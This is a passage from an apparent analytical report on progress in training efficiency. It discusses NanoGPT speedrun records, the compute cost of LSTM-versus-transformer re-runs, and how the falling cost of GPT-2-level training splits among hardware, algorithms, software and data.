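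Jordan agrees that some speedrun tricks are unlikely to help a large model, but reports that the October 2024 version of the speedrun, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag at 2.5 times lower cost than Karpathy's baseline. By then, the small model's training time had fallen by a factor of about 3.5.

The most recent record shows the problem of a fixed target more clearly. In October 2026 Herman Brunborg cut the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds by giving the model hints from stored short sequences of tokens. This sixfold gain was larger than all the earlier improvements since the start of 2025 combined. At face value, the total gain is now about 400-fold in 29 months. Hints about common sequences probably help most when a model is small and has only seconds to learn them, so there is little reason to expect a similar saving in training a leading model.

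The competitions are also useful as a record of methods. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the changes behind the 2025 drop had not been published outside the project, so a study that collects results only from papers would miss them.

### The cost of re-runs and the conditions they can't restore

Small re-runs take little compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips, which were already several years old. Thorough tuning takes far more compute. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents spent two weeks improving only the optimiser and related settings for the speedrun model. They used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours to cut the number of training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930. A fair comparison would require similar effort on the old method, because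 researchers around the world have already tuned the new one.

Training a single LSTM with $10^{20}$ FLOP would be a worthwhile test and would extend the range of the experiments about a thousandfold. The published fits predict that a transformer would match it with roughly a hundredth of the compute. The run looks affordable because it would need about 13 times the compute of the speedrun's 45-minute baseline, though an LSTM would use modern chips less efficiently.

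Running these experiments with more computing power would not recreate the conditions of 2012, because the LSTM had GPT-2's tokeniser, a modern optimiser and a large collection of clean web text, none of which its inventors had. The comparison therefore shows how good the old design could have been with later knowledge. This helps measure the transformer's contribution but understates the progress that developers experienced at the time.

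In a January 2026 statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy calculated that OpenAI spent about \$43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019 and that he could now beat its benchmark score for about \$73. The cost fell 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year, but some of that reduction came from cheaper hardware. Byrnes suggests, only as a plausible guess, that hardware contributed a factor of 6, learning algorithms 5, software optimisation 2.5 and data 8.

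Gundlach tried a similar calculation for Karpathy's 2024 re-creation of GPT-2, which cost \$672. He attributed about a tenfold fall in cost to cheaper hardware and a threefold fall to fewer operations, which left a little over twofold for more efficient use of the chips. But OpenAI never published how many times GPT-2 went through its training text, and later sources give 12, 20 or 100. Gundlach assumed 10, and he found that assuming 20 instead would imply that developers used their chips less efficiently in 2024 than in 2019.
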